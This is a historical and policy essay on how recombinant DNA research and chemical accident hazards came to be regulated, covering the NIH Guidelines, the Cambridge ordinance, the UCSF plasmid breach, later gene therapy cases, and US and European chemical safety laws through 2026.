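Biological containment had three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 required K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually establish itself in the human gut, and a suitable plasmid or virus to carry the foreign DNA. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the carrier further and show in laboratory tests that the foreign DNA would almost never survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals or people.

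Each experiment needed a combination of the two, depending on where the foreign DNA came from. These are some of the requirements for putting unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA, or DNA from an animal virus, into *E. coli*:

| Source of the foreign DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
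| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Monkeys, humans and other primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The committee treated primate DNA as more dangerous than bird DNA because primate genes were more likely to function in people, and because primate tissue might carry viruses that infect people. A scientist who purified a bird gene to 99% and showed it was harmless could use containment one level lower on either scale. Mertz's original experiment would have fallen in the last row of the table. No EK3 system existed by January 1977, so anyone who wanted to do that experiment needed one of the few P4 facilities.

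The Guidelines prohibited using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, transferring genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, and releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. They also prohibited giving microbes a drug resistance that those microbes did not acquire naturally if this might undermine a treatment. Scientists needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product.

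The scientist in charge was the first person responsible for safety, and had to assess the hazard, train the staff and report accidents. The university had to set up a biohazard committee to check equipment and facilities. NIH's reviewers examined the proposed precautions when they considered the grant, and could refer disputes to the advisory committee. That committee had begun with 14 members, all scientists, and added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. The penalty for non-compliance was loss of the grant or contract. This was a serious threat to a university laboratory that depended on NIH money, but the laboratory could not be closed by an inspector or fined by a court.

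The Guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and those it funded. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had said they would apply the same rules to their grantees. The main weakness was that a company spending its own money could ignore them. This was already a practical problem, because Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976 to commercialize the technique. NIH hoped companies would comply voluntarily. Congress considered bills to extend the rules to industry but passed none.

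### Cambridge makes the rules binding

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to adapt a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for P3 experiments. The *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, reported the plan that June, and the city council held two public hearings. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long feuded with the university. In the transcript published as MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople who did not understand the abbreviations it used.

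The council called for a moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a citizens' board studied the question. The city manager appointed seven residents to the board rather than a mix of supporters and opponents of the research. They included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. According to Talbot, none of them had any prior knowledge of recombinant DNA. Cambridge Day recounts that they met twice a week for four months and ran their sessions like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* counts 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation.

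The board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, but his amendment failed (Dalton, 1977, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). On 7 February 1977 the council passed the ordinance 9–0, with Vellucci in favour.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH Guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. The ordinance created a city committee to review proposals and visit laboratories, and it required each institution's own committee to include a community representative with no ties to the institution. Institutions also had to report unusual illnesses among their workers to the city and try to monitor whether bacteria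 used in the experiments were surviving in workers' intestines.

Two clauses made Cambridge's rules stricter than NIH's. The first banned any experiment that needed more containment than P3 with EK2, which ruled out experiments like Mertz's. The second required the city committee to approve any reduction in the containment NIH required for an experiment before it took effect in Cambridge. The second clause mattered because NIH relaxed its rules substantially in December 1978, after experts agreed that recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ.

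Several other towns, including Princeton and Berkeley, made the Guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland. So recombinant DNA came under binding rules without an accident, but only where a local or state government chose to act.

### Was Asilomar a good model?

Defenders of Asilomar regard it as a rare case of prudence. Before anyone was hurt, scientists gave up experiments that might have made their careers. Fredrickson calls the agreement "difficult and commendable". He argues that nobody should judge it by the fact that the feared hazards did not appear, since the participants could not have known they wouldn't. His argument is fair, but he was not a neutral judge, because he had issued the 1976 Guidelines as NIH director.

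Defenders also say that the scientists' openness built public trust, but the evidence for this is weaker. Fredrickson himself describes about five years of "recriminations and anxiety" after the conference, with angry hearings and attempts to stop the research in court. Asilomar may have persuaded officials to trust scientists to propose sensible rules, but it did not reassure people in Cambridge.

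Critics say the discussion was too narrow. Yi cites the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, among others, for the view that the participants treated a social question as a technical one and excluded people whom the technology might affect. The historian of science Susan Wright made a similar argument in *Molecular Politics* (1994). On this view, the scientists asked how to contain the organisms, but not who should control the technology, who would profit from it or whether some uses were wrong.

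Events at the conference largely support the critics. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, circulated an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the public must take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter. They also did not settle the question of commerce, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew of the plan.

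Wider participation might not have produced different safety rules. The Cambridge board included no biologists and heard from both sides at length, yet it recommended precautions only slightly stricter than NIH's. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work. But the board's verdict also concerned safety, so it doesn't address the critics' broader complaint. Still, it suggests that the organisers of Asilomar had less to fear from public involvement than some of them supposed.

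## Why did breaches of the DNA rules bring no federal law?

In February 1977, the month Cambridge made the NIH Guidelines binding, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) learned that they were breaking the Guidelines. The breach became public that September and led to a Senate hearing while Congress was considering bills to turn the Guidelines into law. Congress passed none of them, then or after later breaches, including one in which a patient died. One explanation is that the UCSF breach hurt nobody and the hazard proved small. Another is that scientists and the agency that funded them largely controlled when outsiders learned of the breach and what happened next.

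### The uncertified plasmid

Several groups were racing to clone the rat insulin gene by getting bacteria to copy it on a plasmid, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. For mammalian genes, the Guidelines allowed only plasmids that NIH had certified, and there were two of these in January 1977. Two researchers in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at UCSF had designed a better one, pBR322.

Robert Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997) describes what happened next. NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322 in mid-January but wanted more data before the NIH director certified it. Boyer telephoned the news to his laboratory, and a colleague there told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich took "approved" to mean that he could start. William Rutter, the head of his department, agreed without checking. Another researcher,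 Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

News that the plasmid was uncertified, and that UCSF had used it anyway, spread slowly:

| Date in 1977 | Who learned of the problem | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Ullrich and others in the laboratory | Made no new clones, but went on growing and examining those they had |
| 1 March | Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory | Began talks with two companies about the cloned gene |
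| 16–19 March | DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science | Agreed with Rutter that the laboratory would destroy the clones, without a formal report |
| May | David Martin, chairman of UCSF's biosafety committee | Told his committee on 3 June, but without the full facts |
| 9 September | William Gartland, head of NIH's recombinant DNA office | Wrote to the university for an explanation on 11 October |

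Gartland found out when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned to ask about it. Wade's article appeared on 30 September, nearly eight months after the laboratory had learned of its mistake. By then, rumours were exaggerating what had happened. According to Yi, one reporter asked Boyer whether UCSF had accidentally created a virus that nobody could kill.

The breach was an honest mistake until 4 February. The university's biosafety committee later found "no satisfactory explanation" for the work that followed. Ullrich said in court 18 years later that he did not remember the February meeting (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, *Transcript of Proceedings at Trial*, 1995).

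Money probably played a part. Goodman contacted the drug company Eli Lilly on 9 March and met Boyer's company, Genentech, three days later. His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

Rutter testified that he handled his call to Stetten, NIH's deputy director, so as "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Stetten forgot about the call until October. He had heard about the breach six months before the office that administered the Guidelines did.

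UCSF said at the time that Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with another plasmid, pMB9, which NIH certified on 18 April. He did destroy the bacteria, but he kept the purified DNA. The pMB9 experiments began on 23 April, and Rutter sent a paper to *Science* only 16 days later. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent dispute between the university and Lilly concluded that the published data came from the original pBR322 clones. Several of the DNA fragments in the paper began and ended at exactly the same points as fragments from the first experiment. Lilly's expert on these matches, Walter Gilbert, had led a rival group at Harvard, but Ullrich himself thought it highly unlikely that one of them had arisen by chance.

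The judge refused to enforce the university's patent because of the deception. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reversed that part of his decision in 1997 because the choice of plasmid did not affect whether the invention deserved a patent. But it too said that pBR322 "appears to have been used".

The breach itself was harmless. Tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and NIH certified it on 7 July. Cook-Deegan considers pBR322 safer than the plasmid Ullrich would have had to use under the Guidelines.

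### Senator Stevenson's hearing

Adlai Stevenson III, a Democrat from Illinois, held a hearing on the breach on 8 November 1977. In a candid record of the day, Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, describes Stevenson as fair and persistent. Stevenson asked why UCSF had taken so long to act, why its biosafety committee had learned of the breach so late and why NIH had depended on a journalist. Fredrickson answered that the episode had damaged an administrative process but harmed nobody's health, and that NIH did not want to become a regulator. He knew that NIH's position was weak. Gartland had a staff of one and usually kept no record of telephone calls.

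At the end, Stevenson warned Rutter and Boyer that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on all their colleagues. Fredrickson thought this quite likely, and wondered whether one plasmid would undo years of work on the Guidelines. He concluded that Congress had six months to pass a mild law overriding local rules, or NIH would have to give up on self-regulation.

But Fredrickson also tried to limit the damage. Members of a National Academy of Sciences committee came close to demanding that NIH fully investigate UCSF. He urged them not to, because he feared that the staff of Senator Edward Kennedy, who wanted a stronger law, would use the demand to justify a public inquisition. NIH asked the university for a report instead. NIH and the university both investigated, and neither took further action. The judge in the patent case later found that Rutter had not been candid with the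 senators about the commercial interest in the work, which neither investigation had brought out.

NIH was harder on Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School for missing paperwork than on the UCSF researchers for using a forbidden plasmid. Thomas had publicly called the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments. NIH froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months before concluding that his laboratory had followed the safety rules.

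### The bills

Early in 1977 a federal law seemed almost certain, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that some form of legislation would come. In March, Fredrickson told the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977) that federal agencies had reviewed the existing statutes and found none that clearly covered all recombinant DNA work. The agencies recommended a new law requiring laboratories to obtain a licence and register their projects. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, agreed that the potential hazards justified this "unusual regulation" of basic science.

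Congress considered at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Cook-Deegan counts sixteen. The two most important in 1977 were Kennedy's S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 7897 in the House, sponsored by Paul Rogers of Florida. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that Kennedy wanted an independent commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* adds that the commission would have had inspectors and could have imposed fines of up to $10,000 a day. Rogers preferred to leave regulation to Califano's department.

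Both bills would have extended the Guidelines to private companies. The main dispute was over whether federal rules would override, or "preempt", stricter local ones. Without preemption, any city could do what Cambridge had done. Stanford's genetics department complained in a letter to Kennedy that every locality would then reopen the debate about what was safe (Stanford University School of Medicine papers, 1977). Kennedy thought communities had a right to set stricter rules.

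Harvard lobbied hardest for preemption. Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, a group that hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities, according to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*. When an amendment weakened the preemption clause in Rogers's bill, Harvard withdrew its support, and a senior congressman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Rogers then wrote his own version, which restored the strong clause. A congressional aide quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* called this version "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form".

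A House committee passed that version in March 1978. It let a state or city set its own rules only if they were at least as strict as the federal ones and necessary to protect local health or the environment, according to *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*. By June, Senate aides doubted that Kennedy's bill could pass without a similar clause, and Kennedy was losing interest. He and Stevenson instead asked Califano to impose the Guidelines on everyone under an existing public health law. The department replied that its lawyers thought doing so might exceed his authority, and no bill became law.

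The people who wanted a federal law could not agree on whether it should override local rules. Harvard would have accepted a law that did, and preferred one to a patchwork of local rules, so university opposition alone does not explain why no law passed.

### Scientists change their minds

Opposition from scientists also grew during 1977. Many researchers had initially asked Congress for uniform national rules, according to Fields, but the Kennedy bill alarmed them. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a campaign against it. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, also worked against legislation. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found that some of those who had first warned of the risks were now trying to block the strictest provisions, because new findings had convinced them the work was safe.

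Some of the new evidence was good. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and reached the agreement about K-12 that later let NIH relax its rules. Other researchers showed that bacteria could take up foreign genes without a scientist's help, which made the technique seem less unnatural. Rutter and Goodman had announced the cloning of the insulin gene at a press conference in May, without mentioning the breach. Their result gave politicians a benefit to set against the risks.

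The best-known safety test came too late to affect the bills. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Janet Mertz had abandoned a similar experiment. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. Some preparations with two joined copies did cause infection when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself, and critics took this as evidence that the technique could open new routes for disease. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published the results in 1979, after Congress had lost interest in 1978 and the bills had stalled. The results can help explain why NIH kept relaxing its rules in later years.

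### What changed in the Guidelines

NIH's revised Guidelines took effect in January 1979. They lowered the containment required for most work with *E. coli* and added a procedure for further changes, which the 1976 version had lacked. They also made universities responsible for much of the enforcement. A university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply the Guidelines to all such research on its premises, whoever paid for it. Califano expanded NIH's advisory committee to include more people from outside science, and a former congressman, Ray Thornton, became its chairman.

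Some of these changes addressed what had gone wrong at UCSF. Making the university answerable gave its administrators a reason to find out what their laboratories were doing. But the revised Guidelines also relied more heavily on biosafety committees, and the committee at UCSF had learned of the breach from rumours. NIH did not gain inspectors or the power to impose fines.

Critics suspected that NIH was loosening the rules before Congress could make them permanent. Bernard Talbot of NIH denied this and said the proposals were older than the pending legislation. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained to Chira that NIH had no research programme to measure the risks it was discounting.

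In 1980 and 1981, some Asilomar organisers proposed making the Guidelines voluntary and abolishing the advisory committee. NIH refused, but by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions, according to LeRoy Walters's foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Companies such as Genentech and Lilly submitted their plans to the committee voluntarily. Walters, who served on the committee, estimates that Asilomar and the Guidelines together delayed research by at most two or three years.

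### Three later breaches

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules deliberately. He wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by inserting a working gene into patients' bone marrow cells. His university's review board spent 14 months on the proposal, and all four outside experts it consulted thought the treatment premature. In July 1980, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy, finishing the day before the board rejected his proposal. He used recombinant DNA after telling both patients and his colleagues abroad that he would not.

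Rumours reached NIH within weeks, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department. NIH ended several of his grants and required him to attach its report on the case to his funding applications for three years. NIH could punish Cline severely because he had also broken federal regulations on human experiments, which were binding. Cook-Deegan considers this the more serious violation. Both patients lived for more than a decade, thanks to other treatments.

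The Cline case also led NIH to review gene therapy in advance. A presidential commission on bioethics recommended better oversight in 1982. By 1985 a working group of NIH's advisory committee had written more than 100 questions that anyone proposing to put genes into patients would have to answer. The first authorised experiment took place in 1990. The commission was also responding to a letter that religious leaders had sent President Carter a month before Cline's experiments, so some form of review might have come without the Cline case.

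The next case involved Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, California, that had altered bacteria so that they no longer helped frost form on plants. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave it permission to spray them on strawberries. A few months later the public learned that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its headquarters without permission. The EPA suspended the permit and fined the company $20,000, later reduced to $13,000. Nobody was hurt, and the strawberry trial went ahead in 1987.

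The EPA could act within weeks because pesticide law already covered the bacteria. In June 1986 the White House published a framework that divided responsibility for biotechnology among existing agencies. Officials had published a draft in December 1984, before the rooftop test, so the test did not prompt the framework.

Jesse Gelsinger's death had larger effects. Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. In September 1999, doctors injected him with a virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and he died four days later. The FDA found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and in January 2000 it halted all gene therapy trials at the institute responsible. James Wilson, the institute's director, had founded a company with an interest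 in the work.

NIH then asked researchers elsewhere about trials that used the same type of virus. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events. NIH's Guidelines required them to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. Many of the others had gone to the FDA, which kept such reports confidential. Until someone died, nobody had noticed that breaches of NIH's rule like the one at Pennsylvania were common.

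In 2005 the University of Pennsylvania and a partner hospital together paid about $1 million to settle federal claims, and Wilson accepted limits on his research with human subjects until 2010. By then the FDA had required sponsors of gene therapy trials to submit monitoring plans. NIH had rewritten its reporting rule in 2001 to match the FDA's more closely, and the government had issued guidance on researchers' financial interests. None of this required a new act of Congress, because the FDA could already stop a trial.

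### Was the hazard too small, or the influence too great?

The reassuring evidence about *E. coli* best explains why Congress lost interest. Members had begun drafting bills because experts said the technique might start an epidemic. When most experts stopped saying so, the case for licences and daily fines became much weaker. Support was fading before Wade's article appeared, and a harmless breach of a rule that already looked too strict was unlikely to revive it.

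But that account leaves out the silence of the people involved, who did not disclose the breach until the autumn of 1977. Congress therefore did not have to consider it when it was most inclined to act. Fredrickson's committee of agencies had sent Califano its recommendation for a law on 15 March, and Rutter had his discreet conversation with Fredrickson's deputy one to four days later. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach that spring might have led to a stricter law with more central control. If UCSF had reported its mistake openly, the news might instead have done little harm to self-regulation. Nobody can now tell which would have happened.

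The later cases count against the strongest version of the claim that scientists controlled the response. NIH punished Cline even though he was an eminent researcher. Gelsinger's death led to even tougher action, although wealthy companies were backing gene therapy by then. In both cases someone outside the field, a journalist or a bereaved family, kept up the pressure, and an agency had binding rules to enforce. At UCSF there was no victim, and the only formal penalty NIH could impose was to withdraw its money from one of the most successful laboratories it funded.

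Scientists and universities probably influenced the form of oversight more than whether there was any. They kept the rules flexible and in the hands of an agency that shared their aims. This worked well for *E. coli*, because the hazard was small and the rules could be relaxed as researchers learned more. But reporting suffered, because it depended on laboratories volunteering bad news about themselves. UCSF avoided a formal report in 1977, and gene therapy researchers were still failing to inform NIH in 1999.

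## What did chemical accidents change?

Like the gene therapy researchers who failed to inform NIH, chemical companies once largely chose what to tell outsiders about their hazards. In 1986, after a catastrophic leak in India and a far smaller one in West Virginia, Congress required American factories to publish much of this information. Chemical accidents in Europe also led to binding rules. Accidents in university chemistry laboratories mostly changed how universities trained their staff and what universities could be prosecuted for. The industrial accidents, like the Flixborough explosion, happened at full-scale plants and warehouses rather than in laboratories, but they allow a comparison between hazards that reached the public and hazards that hurt only the people doing the work.

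### Seveso and the Rhine

On 10 July 1976, a reactor overheated at a chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche and made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of disinfectants and herbicides. Workers had stopped for the weekend with a batch unfinished. The mixture kept getting hotter until a safety disc burst, and a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, drifted over the neighbouring town of Seveso.

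The company soon told local officials that something had escaped, but took more than a week to confirm that it was dioxin. Officials began moving people out on 26 July, 16 days after the release, and eventually evacuated more than 700. Nobody died of acute poisoning. Nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease.

In June 1982 the European Community adopted a directive on major accident hazards, usually called the Seveso directive. Companies that handled dangerous substances had to identify the hazards and guard against them. Those with larger quantities also had to send the authorities a safety report and prepare an emergency plan. Governments had to ensure that people living nearby knew what to do in an accident. These duties addressed what went wrong at Seveso, where neither officials nor residents had known what the plant could release.

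Seveso shaped the directive, but so did proposals from British officials, who had been working on major hazards since Flixborough. The six-year delay also suggests that the accident alone did not force governments to act, although some of the delay came from needing every member state to agree. One gap, the movement of hazardous waste between countries, became obvious almost at once. In 1982, a contractor took 41 drums of waste from the Seveso reactor across the French border, and authorities lost track of them until they turned up the next year in a disused slaughterhouse. The Community adopted rules on such shipments in 1984.

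The next big accident happened outside the Community but poisoned a river that flowed through it. On 1 November 1986, a warehouse belonging to the Swiss company Sandoz caught fire near Basel. It held more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, many of them pesticides. Water from the firefighters' hoses washed perhaps 30 tonnes of these into the Rhine, killing eels for hundreds of kilometres downstream. An insurer had warned Sandoz in 1981 that the site had nothing to catch water used to fight a fire, but people living along the river had no way of knowing this.

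The Community had already tightened the directive in 1987, largely in response to the disaster at Bhopal in India. The original version had concentrated on plants that made or processed dangerous chemicals, so in 1988 the Community amended it again to cover many more places that stored them, the kind of site that burned in the Sandoz fire. The directive did not apply in Switzerland, which made its own rules on major accidents in 1991.

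### Bhopal and Institute

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant. The water set off a violent reaction, and about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas spread through the crowded districts nearby. Several safety systems were out of service, including the tank's cooling unit. The gas killed several thousand people within days, and estimates of the eventual toll run to 15,000 or more. Union Carbide has maintained that a worker sabotaged the tank, but many investigators reject that explanation.

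Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. It stopped production there after Bhopal, spent about $5 million on safety and restarted in May 1985. On 11 August 1985, the plant leaked a different mixture, containing a solvent and the pesticide ingredient aldicarb oxime. About 135 people went to hospital, but nobody died. The company was slow to raise the alarm, and its new computer system for predicting the path of a toxic cloud had no data on aldicarb oxime.

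The Institute leak probably did more than the Bhopal disaster to overcome resistance to an American law, although it did far less harm. After Bhopal, companies had argued that American plants had better equipment, better-trained workers and stricter supervision. Many Americans found this easy to believe when the disaster was in a poor country, but much harder once the same company leaked poison over an American town, only months after telling residents that it had made the plant safer. The leak also showed that residents and emergency services still could not quickly find out what they were breathing.

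Pressure grew further that October, when the press reported that a study for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had counted 6,928 accidents involving toxic chemicals in the United States over about five years. The Institute accident was therefore one of many, although most of the others were much smaller.

Congress also had a suitable bill to add disclosure rules to. The taxes that paid for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste, expired in September 1985, and most members wanted to renew the programme. Supporters of disclosure attached their proposals to the renewal bill, which became law on 17 October 1986. The part of the law on disclosure is called the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act.

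The two accidents only partly explain the federal Act. Its rules on emergency planning and prompt warning plainly address what went wrong at Bhopal and Institute. But the Act also required companies to report their routine pollution, which had nothing to do with either accident. In December 1985 the House voted by a majority of one to include chemicals that cause cancer and other long-term harm, not just those that poison people quickly. New Jersey had already passed a right-to-know law in 1983, before Bhopal, after campaigns by trade unions and environmental groups. The accidents gave campaigners a chance to pass a wider measure that some of them had wanted for years.

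### How the right-to-know law works

The Act has four main parts. States must set up emergency commissions, which appoint local committees to plan for chemical accidents. A company that releases more than a set quantity of a listed substance must notify state and local authorities immediately. Companies must also tell local officials and the fire service which hazardous chemicals they store, how much and where.

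The fourth part created the Toxics Release Inventory, an annual public record of pollution. It originally covered about 300 chemicals and only manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees. A factory has to report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The report states how much of the chemical the factory released into air, water and land, and how much it sent elsewhere as waste.

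The Act required EPA to put these reports in a database that anyone could search by computer, which was unusual in 1986. Companies that failed to report faced fines of up to $25,000 a day, and members of the public could sue them. But the Act did not limit what a factory could release, and it let companies estimate their releases instead of installing new monitors.

This rule burdened companies less than a licence or an emission limit, but it was binding, and it gave outsiders information they could not have obtained by asking. The American recombinant DNA rules, by contrast, had set detailed limits on experiments but provided weak ways to check whether laboratories followed them.

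### Did publication change what companies did?

EPA published the first inventory in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) compared how each company's shares moved when the data came out with an estimate of how they would normally have moved given the rest of the market. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the first day. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

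Hamilton's result shows that investors learned something they had not known or had not taken seriously. They may have expected lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter regulation. The result doesn't show that anyone polluted less. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most on the news later cut their reported emissions by more than other companies in their industries. This is better evidence that publicity changed behaviour, though embarrassed managers also had a strong motive to report smaller numbers.

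Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half nationwide between 1988 and 1999. Some of the fall was real, but publication was only partly responsible for it. Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990, and EPA ran a programme that asked companies to voluntarily cut 17 of the most worrying chemicals.

Some of the reported fall may also have come from inaccurate or missing reports rather than lower emissions. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from EPA's air monitors. For some chemicals, the air had improved much less than the reports implied, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid had statistical patterns that suggested inaccurate reporting. In 2008, Lori Bennear found that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts might have come from factories that dropped below the reporting threshold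 and so no longer had to report.

The inventory also let researchers test the industry's own response to Bhopal. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code of good practice for its members. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used inventory data to compare members with other chemical companies, and found that members were improving more slowly. At that time the programme had no real penalties and did not require outside checks, so a poor performer could join for the sake of its reputation. Without the inventory, outsiders would have had to rely mostly on the association's own claims.

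### The 1990 Clean Air Act

The right-to-know law gave people information about hazards but did not require factories to prevent accidents. Congress added that duty in 1990, when it was already rewriting the Clean Air Act. Bhopal was still a recent memory, and in October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers.

Congress required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write a standard to protect workers and EPA to write rules to protect the public. OSHA published its standard in 1992, and EPA published its Risk Management Program in 1996. EPA's program applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed substance. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) explains that each site must work out its worst-case release, review its past accidents, run a prevention programme and co-ordinate its emergency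 plans with local responders. The site then sends EPA a summary. The rules are lighter for sites that have had no recent accident affecting people off-site and whose worst-case release would not reach places such as schools or hospitals.

The Act also created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, modelled on the agency that investigates American air crashes. The Board investigates serious chemical accidents and recommends changes, but ASSP's *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026) notes that it issues no citations. The law also bars people from using the Board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Separating investigation from punishment in this way should make witnesses more willing to talk. EPA and OSHA must respond formally to recommendations the Board sends them, though they can refuse if they give reasons.

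Congress created the Board in 1990, but it nearly failed to start because the Clinton administration decided in the mid-1990s that existing agencies could do its job. It opened in 1998. TribLive reports that the Board had just over 40 employees in early 2026, and that companies tend to follow its advice despite its small size.

### A rule made and unmade

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people, most of them volunteer firefighters and other emergency responders. That August President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety, and EPA used the order to revise the Risk Management Program. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) traces what successive administrations then did with the rule:

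| Year | Administration | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Obama | Required some plants to study safer technology, ordered outside audits after accidents and gave the public more information |
| 2019 | Trump (first term) | Rescinded most of the new prevention duties and some of the disclosure duties |
| 2024 | Biden | Restored many of the 2017 duties and expanded some of them |
| 2026 | Trump (second term) | Proposed to rescind or weaken many of the 2024 duties |

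EPA published the 2017 rule a week before Obama left office. A coalition of companies petitioned against it the next month, and the new administration suspended it. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the suspension but confirmed that EPA could change the rule if it followed proper procedure and gave good reasons. Most of the new requirements never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026).

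The link between the West explosion and the rule was weaker than this sequence implies. Ammonium nitrate, the material that exploded, is not on EPA's list for the programme, and EPA did not add it in 2017 or 2024. In 2016, federal investigators concluded that somebody had started the fire deliberately, and EPA later cited that finding as a reason to reconsider the rule. The explosion put chemical safety on the agenda, but the general reform that officials wrote mostly reflected older concerns.

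A new accident did not stop EPA from rolling back the rule either. Two explosions occurred 13 hours apart at a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, on 27 November 2019, and EPA published the rollback three weeks later.

The 2024 rule required plants in some industries to consider whether they could use a less dangerous chemical or process, and required some of those plants to adopt at least one practicable safeguard. This is the costliest part of the rule, and the 2026 proposal would remove most of it. EPA estimates that the whole proposal would save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year, including $169 million from no longer having to put safer technology in place. Plants would still have to consider safer options only for new processes in the programme's strictest tier. The proposal would also end the public's right to request hazard information directly from a plant. People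 would have to use an EPA website instead, and Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* points out that EPA would remove the site's map and limit searches to the name of a plant or county.

EPA mainly argues that it lacks specific data showing that the requirements reduce accidents. But little national data could exist, because most of the requirements had never applied. The 2017 requirements largely lapsed before companies had to comply, and Duvall, Lanham and colleagues (2026) note in *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* that several of the duties EPA now wants to change were not due to begin until May 2027. EPA's concern about security is more reasonable, since a searchable map of dangerous plants might help attackers as well as people living nearby.

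The American Chemistry Council (2026), the industry's main trade association, welcomed the proposal as more "data-driven". Environmental groups oppose it. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* counts more than 2,800 incidents at regulated sites since 2004, with 113 deaths. These figures come from the companies' own reports, so they are probably not inflated, but they don't measure how many of the accidents the 2024 rule would have prevented.

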